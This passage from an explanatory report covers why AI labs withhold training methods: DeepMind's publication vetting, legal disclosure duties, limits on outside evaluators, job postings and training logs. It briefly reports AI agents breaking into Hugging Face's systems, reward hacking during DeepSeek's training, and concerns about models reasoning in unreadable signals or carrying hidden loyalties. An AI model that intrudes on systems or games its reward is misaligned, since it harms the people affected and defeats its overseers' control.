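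A second study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), used funding acknowledgements to identify company-funded papers among 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Company-funded papers made up 4% of the total in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

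Acknowledgements are an odd way to measure what companies publish, because a university team with a Google grant will usually thank Google, whereas Google's own researchers may see no reason to thank their employer. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder. Their title refers to "Big Tech", but they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, and had found 216 of these even before they searched the less common funders. Their data also lacked NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences, so they substituted another conference.

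Both studies place industry's peak at around the same time, which is mildly reassuring, but they share four conferences, so they are not fully independent. The funding data end in 2022, before GPT-4 and most of the changes in technical reports. At best, they show that companies had started to retreat from conferences before OpenAI stopped describing its models.

### How the counts can disagree

These measures use different units. The transparency index scores a company on one leading model, Stanford HAI counts models, and the conference studies count papers. A company can do well on one measure and badly on another in the same year. Google, for example, can present many well-documented papers at a conference while withholding Gemini's parameter count.

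Some measures of disclosure can improve because companies are withholding more. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year. Sixty are on general topics, and 45 of those share code. The other 40 are about the company's commercial models, and only 5 of those share code, so half of all the papers do. If the company stops publishing anything about its commercial models, the share of published papers with code rises to 75% (45 of 60), although outsiders have lost 40 papers, including 5 with code. Coakley and colleagues' explanation of their results would work in much the same way.

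Growth in the field can have a similar effect. Most of the additional conference papers since 2014 come from outside the few frontier labs, so the average paper can become more open regardless of what those labs disclose. Conversely, industry's share of papers can shrink because universities submit more, even if no company withholds anything.

Companies can also publish outside conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that Meta released its report on the first LLaMA model as a preprint, and OpenAI put the GPT-4 report on its own website. A count of conference papers would miss both reports, although Meta described its model in far more detail than OpenAI did. A fall in conference papers therefore includes both work that companies withheld and work they published elsewhere, and the only way to tell them apart is to read the documents.

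## Why labs withhold methods and what can make them disclose

The conference counts include only company papers that someone inside the company agreed to release. Outsiders rarely see how companies make that decision, and the fullest account concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The scientists said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

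### How a paper gets out of Google DeepMind

A DeepMind researcher who wants to publish a result has to convince several people at the company that the paper is worth releasing, according to *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post about the newspaper's report. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that papers of interest to competitors go through a stricter review, after which the lab can approve them, hold them back for up to six months, or refuse them. The embargo covers papers that DeepMind considers strategic, particularly on generative AI.

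DeepMind's reviewers count it against a paper if it would help a rival or contains sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also said that DeepMind had held back papers that showed Google's own models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither kind of paper would teach a rival much about training, so the reviewers seem to be protecting the company's image, and perhaps its relations with competitors, as well as its methods.

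Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats a current researcher's remark to the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it while Google was slow to turn it into products. That history gives managers a reason to be cautious about publishing.

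According to the blog, DeepMind replied that under the new process researchers learn early which work they can publish, which saves them wasted effort, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both claims may well be true, but hundreds of papers on other subjects would not replace a few on how to train Gemini. And if researchers learn early that a project is unpublishable, they will not write the paper, so even a complete list of refused papers would understate how much the lab withholds.

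Requiring more people to approve a paper can also reduce how many are published. If four reviewers must each consent, and each independently approves 85% of papers, only about 52% get through. Real reviewers probably agree with one another more often than that, so more would pass, but a company can publish considerably fewer papers even if no single reviewer is strict.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, gave a first-hand account of the same process a few weeks before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explains that he left DeepMind after seven years because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He says he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. He blames the leadership and praises his colleagues and immediate managers. This is one departing employee's view, and he chose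 not to publish his specific complaints, but he wrote under his own name, whereas the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

The review process may have changed since. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis handed over day-to-day operations of DeepMind in August 2026. His successor in that role reports directly to Google's chief executive, and employees say the change pulls DeepMind closer to the rest of Google. The change makes a return to freer publication seem unlikely, though it is not evidence about the review process itself.

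### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Labs and their critics give four main reasons for withholding methods: competition, misuse, theft, and legal exposure over training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Each reason justifies withholding some parts of a technical report much better than others.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The definition covers model designs, training procedures, ways of cleaning data, post-training methods, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper or better to run. It excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already widely known. The report explains how a company could protect an insight but takes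 no position on which insights it should protect.

Competition gives labs a strong reason to withhold methods. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival using six-month-old methods would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match a lab using current ones. When a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a six-month embargo could be worth a lot. The estimate covers many techniques together, so withholding any single paper would usually be worth much less.

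A rival who learns that a model has two trillion parameters, by contrast, still doesn't know how to train it. The count does give the rival some idea of what the model costs to run, and therefore of the developer's profit margins. That is a commercial reason for secrecy, but a much weaker one than protecting an insight. The same is true of total training compute, which outsiders can often estimate anyway.

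The RAND team points out that a training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, so publishing one mainly helps a handful of large companies. They use DeepSeek to illustrate how good algorithms can make up for a shortage of hardware. This example needs care, because DeepSeek's quoted $5.6 million for its final run leaves out earlier experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek also made some of the improvements itself and then published them, so its success is better evidence that algorithms are valuable than that secrecy protects them.

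Rivals may soon learn a technique even if a lab doesn't publish it. The experts RAND consulted thought that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They ranked human sources, including former employees and staff who talk too freely, as the most serious threat. Engineers also move between labs. Secrecy may well keep methods from universities and the public for longer than it keeps them from competitors.

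This evidence has limits. RAND consulted twenty experts, most of them in security, and only one had a background in AI research. The report's appendix takes its examples of valuable insights from published papers. These include the Transformer and DeepMind's advice on dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Outsiders can't list the secret insights, so estimates of their value rely on analogy with techniques that are now public.

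The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a different set of items. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that post-training and inference techniques may deserve particular attention. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), prompting, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in steps) are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model that anyone can download. A pre-training recipe needs a large cluster of chips, so it could help a hostile state but would be of little use to a lone criminal. Publishing a parameter count probably would not help anyone do harm.

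OpenAI's appeal to safety can also mean, more broadly, that publishing speeds up every developer, including careless ones. According to the RAND team, whether general improvements should spread is highly contested. Because this safety argument covers nearly every useful technique, a lab acting on it would be as secretive as one protecting its commercial interests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a lab's behaviour which motive is at work.

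The risk of theft gives labs a reason for secrecy, because guarding a technique against spies is pointless if the company also publishes it. Even an incomplete report could help a spy if it lists contributors, since the list shows which employees know what. RAND describes five levels of protection, from one that stops amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend to one that might stop a state operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars. Publication reviews first appear at the fourth level, along with strict rules on foreign travel. DeepMind was already vetting papers in 2025, which suggests that its review served mainly commercial purposes.

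Stronger security would also reduce what staff can reveal. In one RAND scenario, a data researcher needs to know how the efficiency of her company's secret training recipe depends on the data. In a company with no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level of protection she receives only a summary, and at the fifth she does not know who works on the recipe. Few people in such a company could describe the whole method in a paper or to a regulator.

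The last reason is legal. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that developers became secretive about data partly to avoid liability. If a developer names its sources, copyright holders can check whether it used their work, and privacy regulators can check whether it used personal information. Developers therefore have an incentive to stay silent about sources, but this silence benefits only the developer, because disclosure would help people who may have a claim against it. Avoiding liability is also a weak reason for hiding how the developer filtered the text.

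The table gives rough judgements for the main items. Nobody has measured them.

| Item | Help to a rival lab | Help to someone planning harm | Legal risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count and training compute | Slight; a hint about running costs | Almost none | Slight; some laws apply above a compute threshold |
| Names of data sources | Moderate | Slight | High |
| Recipe for filtering and mixing data | High | Slight | Low |
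| Architecture and training settings | High, for labs with enough chips | Slight without a large cluster | Almost none |
| Post-training recipe | High | Moderate, because it is cheap to apply | Moderate if it uses customers' conversations |
| Safety test results | Slight | Some, if they reveal unfixed weaknesses | Moderate |

None of the four reasons explains well why labs withhold parameter counts and compute figures. The simplest explanation is that a company gains almost nothing by releasing them, and readers no longer expect it to once its competitors have stopped.

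### Why labs publish anyway

Recruiting is the best documented reason for labs to disclose methods. Many researchers want to publish because their standing outside the company depends on it, and Carlini's move shows that a lab can lose a researcher who isn't free to do so. He considered founding a nonprofit and applying to universities, then joined Anthropic after more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff. As far as he could tell, Anthropic shared his view of what to publish. It published its safety research because it thought safety should not be a competitive advantage, but it did not publish its work on training the best models or designing products, which it did not regard as research. Carlini says he received some special treatment and doesn't know whether others would get the same assurances. A less sought-after researcher may have little bargaining power.

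Publication also earns a company prestige. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and has been used by more than two million researchers in 190 countries. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian startup that benefits when large labs publish. She told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project of that importance so readily under the new rules. Her concern seems overstated, because the reported embargo applies to generative AI and AlphaFold would not help a competitor build a better chatbot.

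A company may publish something to make it the standard that others follow. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The protocol is an interface, so it becomes more valuable as more people use it. This motive gives labs little reason to disclose training methods, which lose value as they spread.

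Companies that are behind have another reason to publish: to weaken a rival's advantage. If a leading lab profits from a technique that only it understands, a competitor can remove much of that advantage by explaining the technique publicly, and gives up little itself. DeepSeek's report on R1 had this effect on American labs, though it is unclear whether DeepSeek intended it. Meta's record fits this motive, since it released its Llama models while it trailed the leaders and then kept Muse Spark closed, but it may have had other reasons.

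These motives and objections imply that labs will still publish some kinds of work. Applications to science bring prestige without helping competitors' products. Labs also have reason to publish interfaces and tools they want others to adopt, and techniques that rivals already know. They are more likely to publish favourable test results than unfavourable ones. Full training recipes come mostly from companies trying to catch up, or from public and non-profit projects with no commercial lead to defend.

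Safety research is less predictable. According to Carlini, Anthropic publishes a lot of it, but he is a security researcher who left DeepMind because of its rules. Individual personalities also affect what gets published, since some DeepMind papers exist because one well-known employee would not accept a refusal.

### What the law brings out, and for whom

Governments can compel disclosure and choose who receives it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare two quite different documents.

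The first is technical documentation, which a developer must keep up to date and provide on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the data's sources and how the developer selected it, and the compute and energy used. These are almost exactly the details OpenAI refused to publish about GPT-4. Officials who receive the documentation must keep trade secrets confidential, so it may improve supervision without the public learning anything.

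The second document is a public summary of the training data, which must follow a Commission template. Blankvoort and colleagues developed a framework for grading these summaries and applied it to five, mostly from open-source developers. Only the summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss public-sector model, earned the highest marks, and Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM also passed.

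In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues reported finding no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data in other documentation, which falls well short of the template. The duty to publish summaries took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until later in 2026, and Blankvoort and colleagues presume that the companies were exploiting this gap. The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to provide summaries for models they put on the market before the duty began, so not every missing summary was a breach.

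Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a summary, rich companies can too. Rich companies do have the labour, but labour is probably not the obstacle. The Apertus developers had already decided to open their data, so the summary did not expose them to lawsuits or lost advantage. A company with undisclosed sources could face both. Blankvoort and colleagues also find significant shortcomings in the template. Even full compliance would mainly reveal sources, and a reader could not rebuild a developer's filters from a summary.

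California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about risk. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

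SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its data sources, parameter counts or training methods. A company may also redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, provided it keeps the full version for five years and explains what it removed and why, to the extent it can without revealing those secrets. The law therefore requires something like a system card but does not reverse the decline in technical reports.

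Political pressure without a legal duty has had modest results. Google had publicly committed at an international AI summit to report on the safety of its models. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter from British politicians complaining that the company had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised report. Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the preview. The company decided what went into the card, and the lawmakers objected that it lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations. A spokesperson defended the company's conduct.

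### Who controls what evaluators publish

Outside evaluators can learn things that a company would never put in a paper, but the company decides what they see and often what they can repeat. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a report in May 2026 on the risk that companies lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes how this worked in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026).

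METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which each question had to have a clear link to the risk of misaligned models. METR could ask, for example, whether a model's design let it reason in internal signals that people cannot read. All four companies said they did not use such designs, which disclosed something about their methods, although METR had to take their word for it. METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before the companies sent them, and the companies could redact the information they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material, and when wider discussion became possible, colleagues raised many considerations the group had missed.

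In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them days later. By October the companies were negotiating the details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

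The companies worried that embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab, might carry its secrets to a competitor. One proposal would have lab employees watch these evaluators at work, and another would bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at a second lab at the same time. The concern is reasonable because a short conversation can easily transfer an insight. But commercially sensitive information can also be relevant to judging risk, and one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

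Anthropic replied that the claim about seeking significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. But it partly confirmed the report by reserving the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

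OpenAI's distinction matters less than it may seem. A company that cannot veto a report but can remove anything confidential still controls the passages about training, because most training details are confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that can prevent an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are ordinary in the technology industry, but an evaluator's report may be the only independent account the public gets.

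The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how this can work. Agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost.

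The evaluators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its next visit may hold back without being asked. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access.

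More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in late September lists independent evaluation among its four measures but does not specify how companies should conduct it. Until a law or common standard sets the terms, each evaluator has to negotiate them with the company it is judging.

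### The case for opening everything

Publication review, redaction and confidential filing all let the company decide what others may know. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed removing that discretion. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China, centred on "total research transparency", that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

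As Cotra explains the idea, anyone could see roughly what AI researchers can see, including training code, designs and the curves that show how performance grows with scale. Anyone could also run any experiment the researchers can run. The model weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data. If one side disliked something the other was doing, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

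Cotra sees two main advantages in openness. Scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts matter, so they could find problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Enforcement would be easier, because outsiders could look at what a company was doing. Rival companies' researchers would be especially useful monitors, since they have the expertise and a motive to complain. Openness would also make it much harder for a company to build a hidden loyalty to itself into a model that a government relies on.

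Cotra also states the main objections. Governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Each participant would gain access to everyone else's methods, but the leading company and country would give up the most and gain the least. The plan cannot work without them, so they would have to value the slowdown more than their lead.

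Open methods would also reach people who had not signed any agreement. That matters most for the post-training techniques that RAND worries about, because applying them does not take a large cluster. Under the plan, algorithms would spread, but the aim is to make most progress depend on training compute, which governments can probably monitor more easily than ideas. This addresses the problem better for frontier training runs than for a small group improving a downloaded model.

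Transparency also covers only the research that people know about. A government or company that wanted to cheat could move its most promising experiments to a secret site and still benefit from reading everyone else's work. Inspectors would still need a way to find hidden chips. Cotra thinks the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited regime of checks by outside auditors, and warns that anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems.

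## Outside evidence about the unpublished work

Governments seem unlikely to require labs to disclose their research soon, so outsiders must rely on what companies reveal for other reasons. Companies have to advertise jobs to hire engineers and publish accounts to sell shares. A few teams also credit everyone who worked on a model, or release a diary of a training run. These sources rarely explain a method, but they show what kinds of work go into a model, including some that almost never appear in papers.

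### Job postings

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs that leading labs were advertising in early March 2026 by type of work. Research made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work, which includes engineers who help customers use the models, made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

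These shares don't show that labs are doing less research. If a company goes from 20 research roles out of 100 openings to 40 out of 400, its research share halves while its number of research openings doubles. OpenAI had only about 50 research openings. Its 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 open roles, and 7% of those were in research.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that they counted job openings, which may be quite different from a company's current staff. Twenty openings could be for a large team or one that doesn't exist yet, and a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none.

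Counting open roles on a single day gives too much weight to jobs that are slow to fill. Suppose a lab advertises ten post-training jobs and ten data-labelling jobs every month, and fills the post-training jobs in three weeks and the labelling jobs in ten. On a typical day its careers page would show about seven post-training jobs and 23 labelling jobs, although the lab hires equal numbers of each. Counting new listings over time avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which Epoch was still updating in late November 2026.

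Individual job postings give more detail about training than the totals do. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and software scores the result. That team also manages outside suppliers. A second Anthropic team was building highly realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training methods that use simulators, automatically generated feedback, and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. The training section of the Astra system card mentions reinforcement learning only in general terms, so these postings are better evidence that building environments has become a substantial activity. They don't show what the environments contain or how well they work.

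A lack of job postings can also be misleading. In March, xAI listed 27 open roles in human data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed no dedicated labelling roles. Denain and Hutcheson point out that the other three labs also use human labellers on a large scale but tend to outsource the work or hire less visibly.

Job postings also don't show work that labs give to their own models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A lab that runs more experiments this way may not need to advertise more jobs.

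### The people credited for GPT-4

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size but ended its technical report with a list of who had worked on what. The list sorts about 60 work groups into seven blocks, from pre-training to deployment. It was probably the most detailed public account of how a frontier lab divided its labour at the time.

In its pre-training credits, OpenAI listed 36 people under data and 24 under "training run babysitting", which means watching the main run and fixing whatever breaks. It listed 15 under optimisation and architecture, the subject of many of the best-known papers about language models. Three other groups covered software for training across many processors (13 people), enlarging the computing cluster (ten), and checking that the hardware gave correct results (eight).

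The job titles give a similar picture. OpenAI named 18 core contributors to pre-training, and at least ten had titles concerned with computers, networks, speed or the correctness of software and hardware. One was "uptime and stability lead". Only five had titles that mentioned optimisation or architecture, and two of those titles also covered data.

Data also dominated post-training. OpenAI credited 39 people with work on the datasets for reinforcement learning and alignment, 25 with the software for collecting and handling that data, and 12 with the main post-training runs.

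These counts of names don't measure time spent. Someone who helped with a dataset for a week counts as much as someone who spent a year on it, and many people appear in several groups. Seven of the 15 people under optimisation and architecture also appear under babysitting. The data group may be large because many people each contributed a little, while a few specialists could have spent most of their year on the optimiser.

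The list also reveals little about projects OpenAI abandoned, because it credits work on a model the company released. It dates from March 2023, before labs put so much effort into reasoning models and agents. RAND's security concern about naming contributors gives companies a reason not to publish such a detailed list again.

### Training logs

GPT-4's credits list two dozen people who looked after the pre-training run but don't describe their daily work. The best account of that kind of work comes from a team at Meta that set out to match GPT-3 and released OPT-175B in 2022, together with its working notes. According to *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, the logbook is 114 pages long and records the work of the on-call engineers who kept training going. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company released its notes to make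 it easier for other researchers to build on the work.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months of training on 992 GPUs. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed suspect ones and continued from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. The team replaced more than 100 machines and estimates that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times.

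The model's loss, or prediction error, also started rising at several points. The team found that it could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. It also tried a simpler optimiser mid-run, but switched back when progress stalled. Before the main run, it had dropped some sources of text because they seemed to make a 1.3-billion-parameter test model unstable. Papers seldom describe decisions like these, because readers interested in the finished model don't need them.

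Two later accounts from Meta show how this work changed with scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. About 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 GPUs.

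Assuming eight GPUs per server, OPT had about 14 restarts a day per 1,000 servers, and Llama 3 had about 3.8. The OPT figure includes only hardware failures, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. Manual work fell much further. The Llama 3 team had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days because automation handled the rest.

A count of failures is therefore a poor measure of how much labour a run needs. Some of the labour had moved into building the automation. Salpekar and colleagues, for example, describe a tool that finds the server holding up a stalled job. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test it, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

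The remaining faults can be very hard to find. In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The team identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed with diagnostic tools that it was faulty. This account also reveals the total parameter count of a very large model, which labs now often leave out of a model's documentation.

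At 100,000 GPUs, engineering of this kind can matter as much as a better algorithm. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. They divide the GPUs into groups and restart only the group that failed while the others continue. They estimate that this raises useful time to 80%, nearly doubling the training a company gets from the same machines.

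Published failure counts are hard to compare between companies. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that detected about 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. Per GPU per day, that is roughly 100 times the rate of interruptions for Llama 3, yet the ByteDance system spent 97% of its time on effective training. The companies must have been counting different things, since ByteDance reported every failure it detected and Meta reported only events that stopped the run.

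Smaller developers have also published accounts of their problems. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a new cluster, where GPUs were more likely to be faulty and the team later had to queue behind other users. It adds that developers have rarely released complete logbooks. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) taught a pre-training course based on its own runs, with sessions on preparing data, shared file systems and automatic restarts.

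Software faults can waste a lot of computing without stopping a run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists several that slowed the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Correcting a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster, and skipping unnecessary padding (filler that brings data to a convenient size) gave another 14.5%. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 30%, which the field takes about three months to achieve at the rate of algorithmic progress that RAND cites. These fixes removed inefficiencies in the team's own code, so they might not help anyone else, and few conferences would accept a paper about them.

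Training logs are also biased. They start when a big run starts, so they cover broken machines in much more detail than how the team chose the design. Most come from small developers or from Meta when it was releasing its models' weights. The problems also change with each generation of hardware. Faulty GPU processors were once Meta's most common cause of interruptions, but they rank fourth in Salpekar and colleagues' later table, behind memory faults and others. An old log can still show that debugging takes a lot of work, but it is a poor guide to what engineers at a frontier lab are debugging now.

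### Failed ideas

Failed research ideas leave much less evidence than broken machines. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is unusual in describing two. The first was a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The process reward model also led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well without doing the task properly, and retraining the reward model took extra resources.

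The second was Monte Carlo tree search, the method DeepMind's Go programs used to explore possible moves. DeepSeek had its model break answers into parts and search over them, guided by another model that estimated how promising each part was. Go has a fairly well-defined set of moves, but the number of possible continuations of a text grows enormously with its length. The guiding model was also hard to train, so the system could not improve itself through repeated searches.

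Both ideas seemed reasonable, so a competitor who read that they failed could save money. But DeepSeek doesn't give enough detail to show how much work went into them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, notes that DeepSeek says only that both attempts came in the early stages of the project. DeepSeek doesn't say whether they came before or after R1-Zero, the version that first showed the simpler method working, so a reader can't tell whether these failures led DeepSeek to that method.

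A project of this size probably had more than two failed ideas, and authors tend to describe the ones with an interesting explanation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports more mundane problems, such as early post-training data with too many emojis and exclamation marks and an overly apologetic tone. The team wrote rules to remove or rebalance such data, and went through six rounds of data collection and training. It also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method, but preferred a method that needed less compute and produced models that followed instructions better. Each of these remarks takes up only a few lines in a very long report, so a reader can easily miss how much work they represent.

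### How labs divide their computing

Spending figures cover both failed and successful ideas but don't distinguish between them. Denain and Wu, building on an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Press reports said OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers. They also mentioned $1 billion for research compute, but this was an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years".

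Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread its research cost over two years, and so counted $2 billion for 2024. It added this to the training cost to get a total of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training. The final runs cost about $480 million, or about 10% of that total. The share would be 12% if OpenAI had spread the research cost over one year and 8% over three, so the main conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption.

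It depends on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI says readers should not treat them as completely reliable.

The two Chinese companies' figures come from documents they filed before selling shares in Hong Kong, which are probably more dependable on total spending. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over the year examined, and Z.ai spent $216 million. The cost of their final runs is less certain. Hailuo 02 accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost, and Denain and Wu's range for that model was $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research compute spending that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the total.

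Final training runs also use chips more efficiently than experiments do, since experimental clusters often sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

At all three companies, most of the spending paid for work that outsiders can't identify. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on such work in 2024. That could pay for 45 failed training runs at $100 million each or, at $2 per GPU-hour, more than 13,000 experiments that each used 1,000 GPUs for a week. Researchers' daily work would be very different in these two cases, but the spending total is consistent with both.

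The same distinction explains the confusion over DeepSeek's costs, because the $5.6 million quoted for V3 covers only the final run. If final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research computing, as at the three companies above, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, because those percentages cover all of a company's models over about a year. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000. It disclosed this in the supplementary material to the peer-reviewed version of its paper, eight months after the first version.

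Compute budgets have grown a lot since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's committed compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A total like this also covers serving customers, so it doesn't show whether spending on experiments still exceeds spending on final training runs by as much.

### Estimating training compute from outside

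Estimates of a final run's cost usually start from its training compute, which outsiders can calculate in two main ways, depending on what they know.

Outsiders who know a model's size and how much text it trained on can estimate the computation used to train it with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of six operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, so the calculation counts only those.

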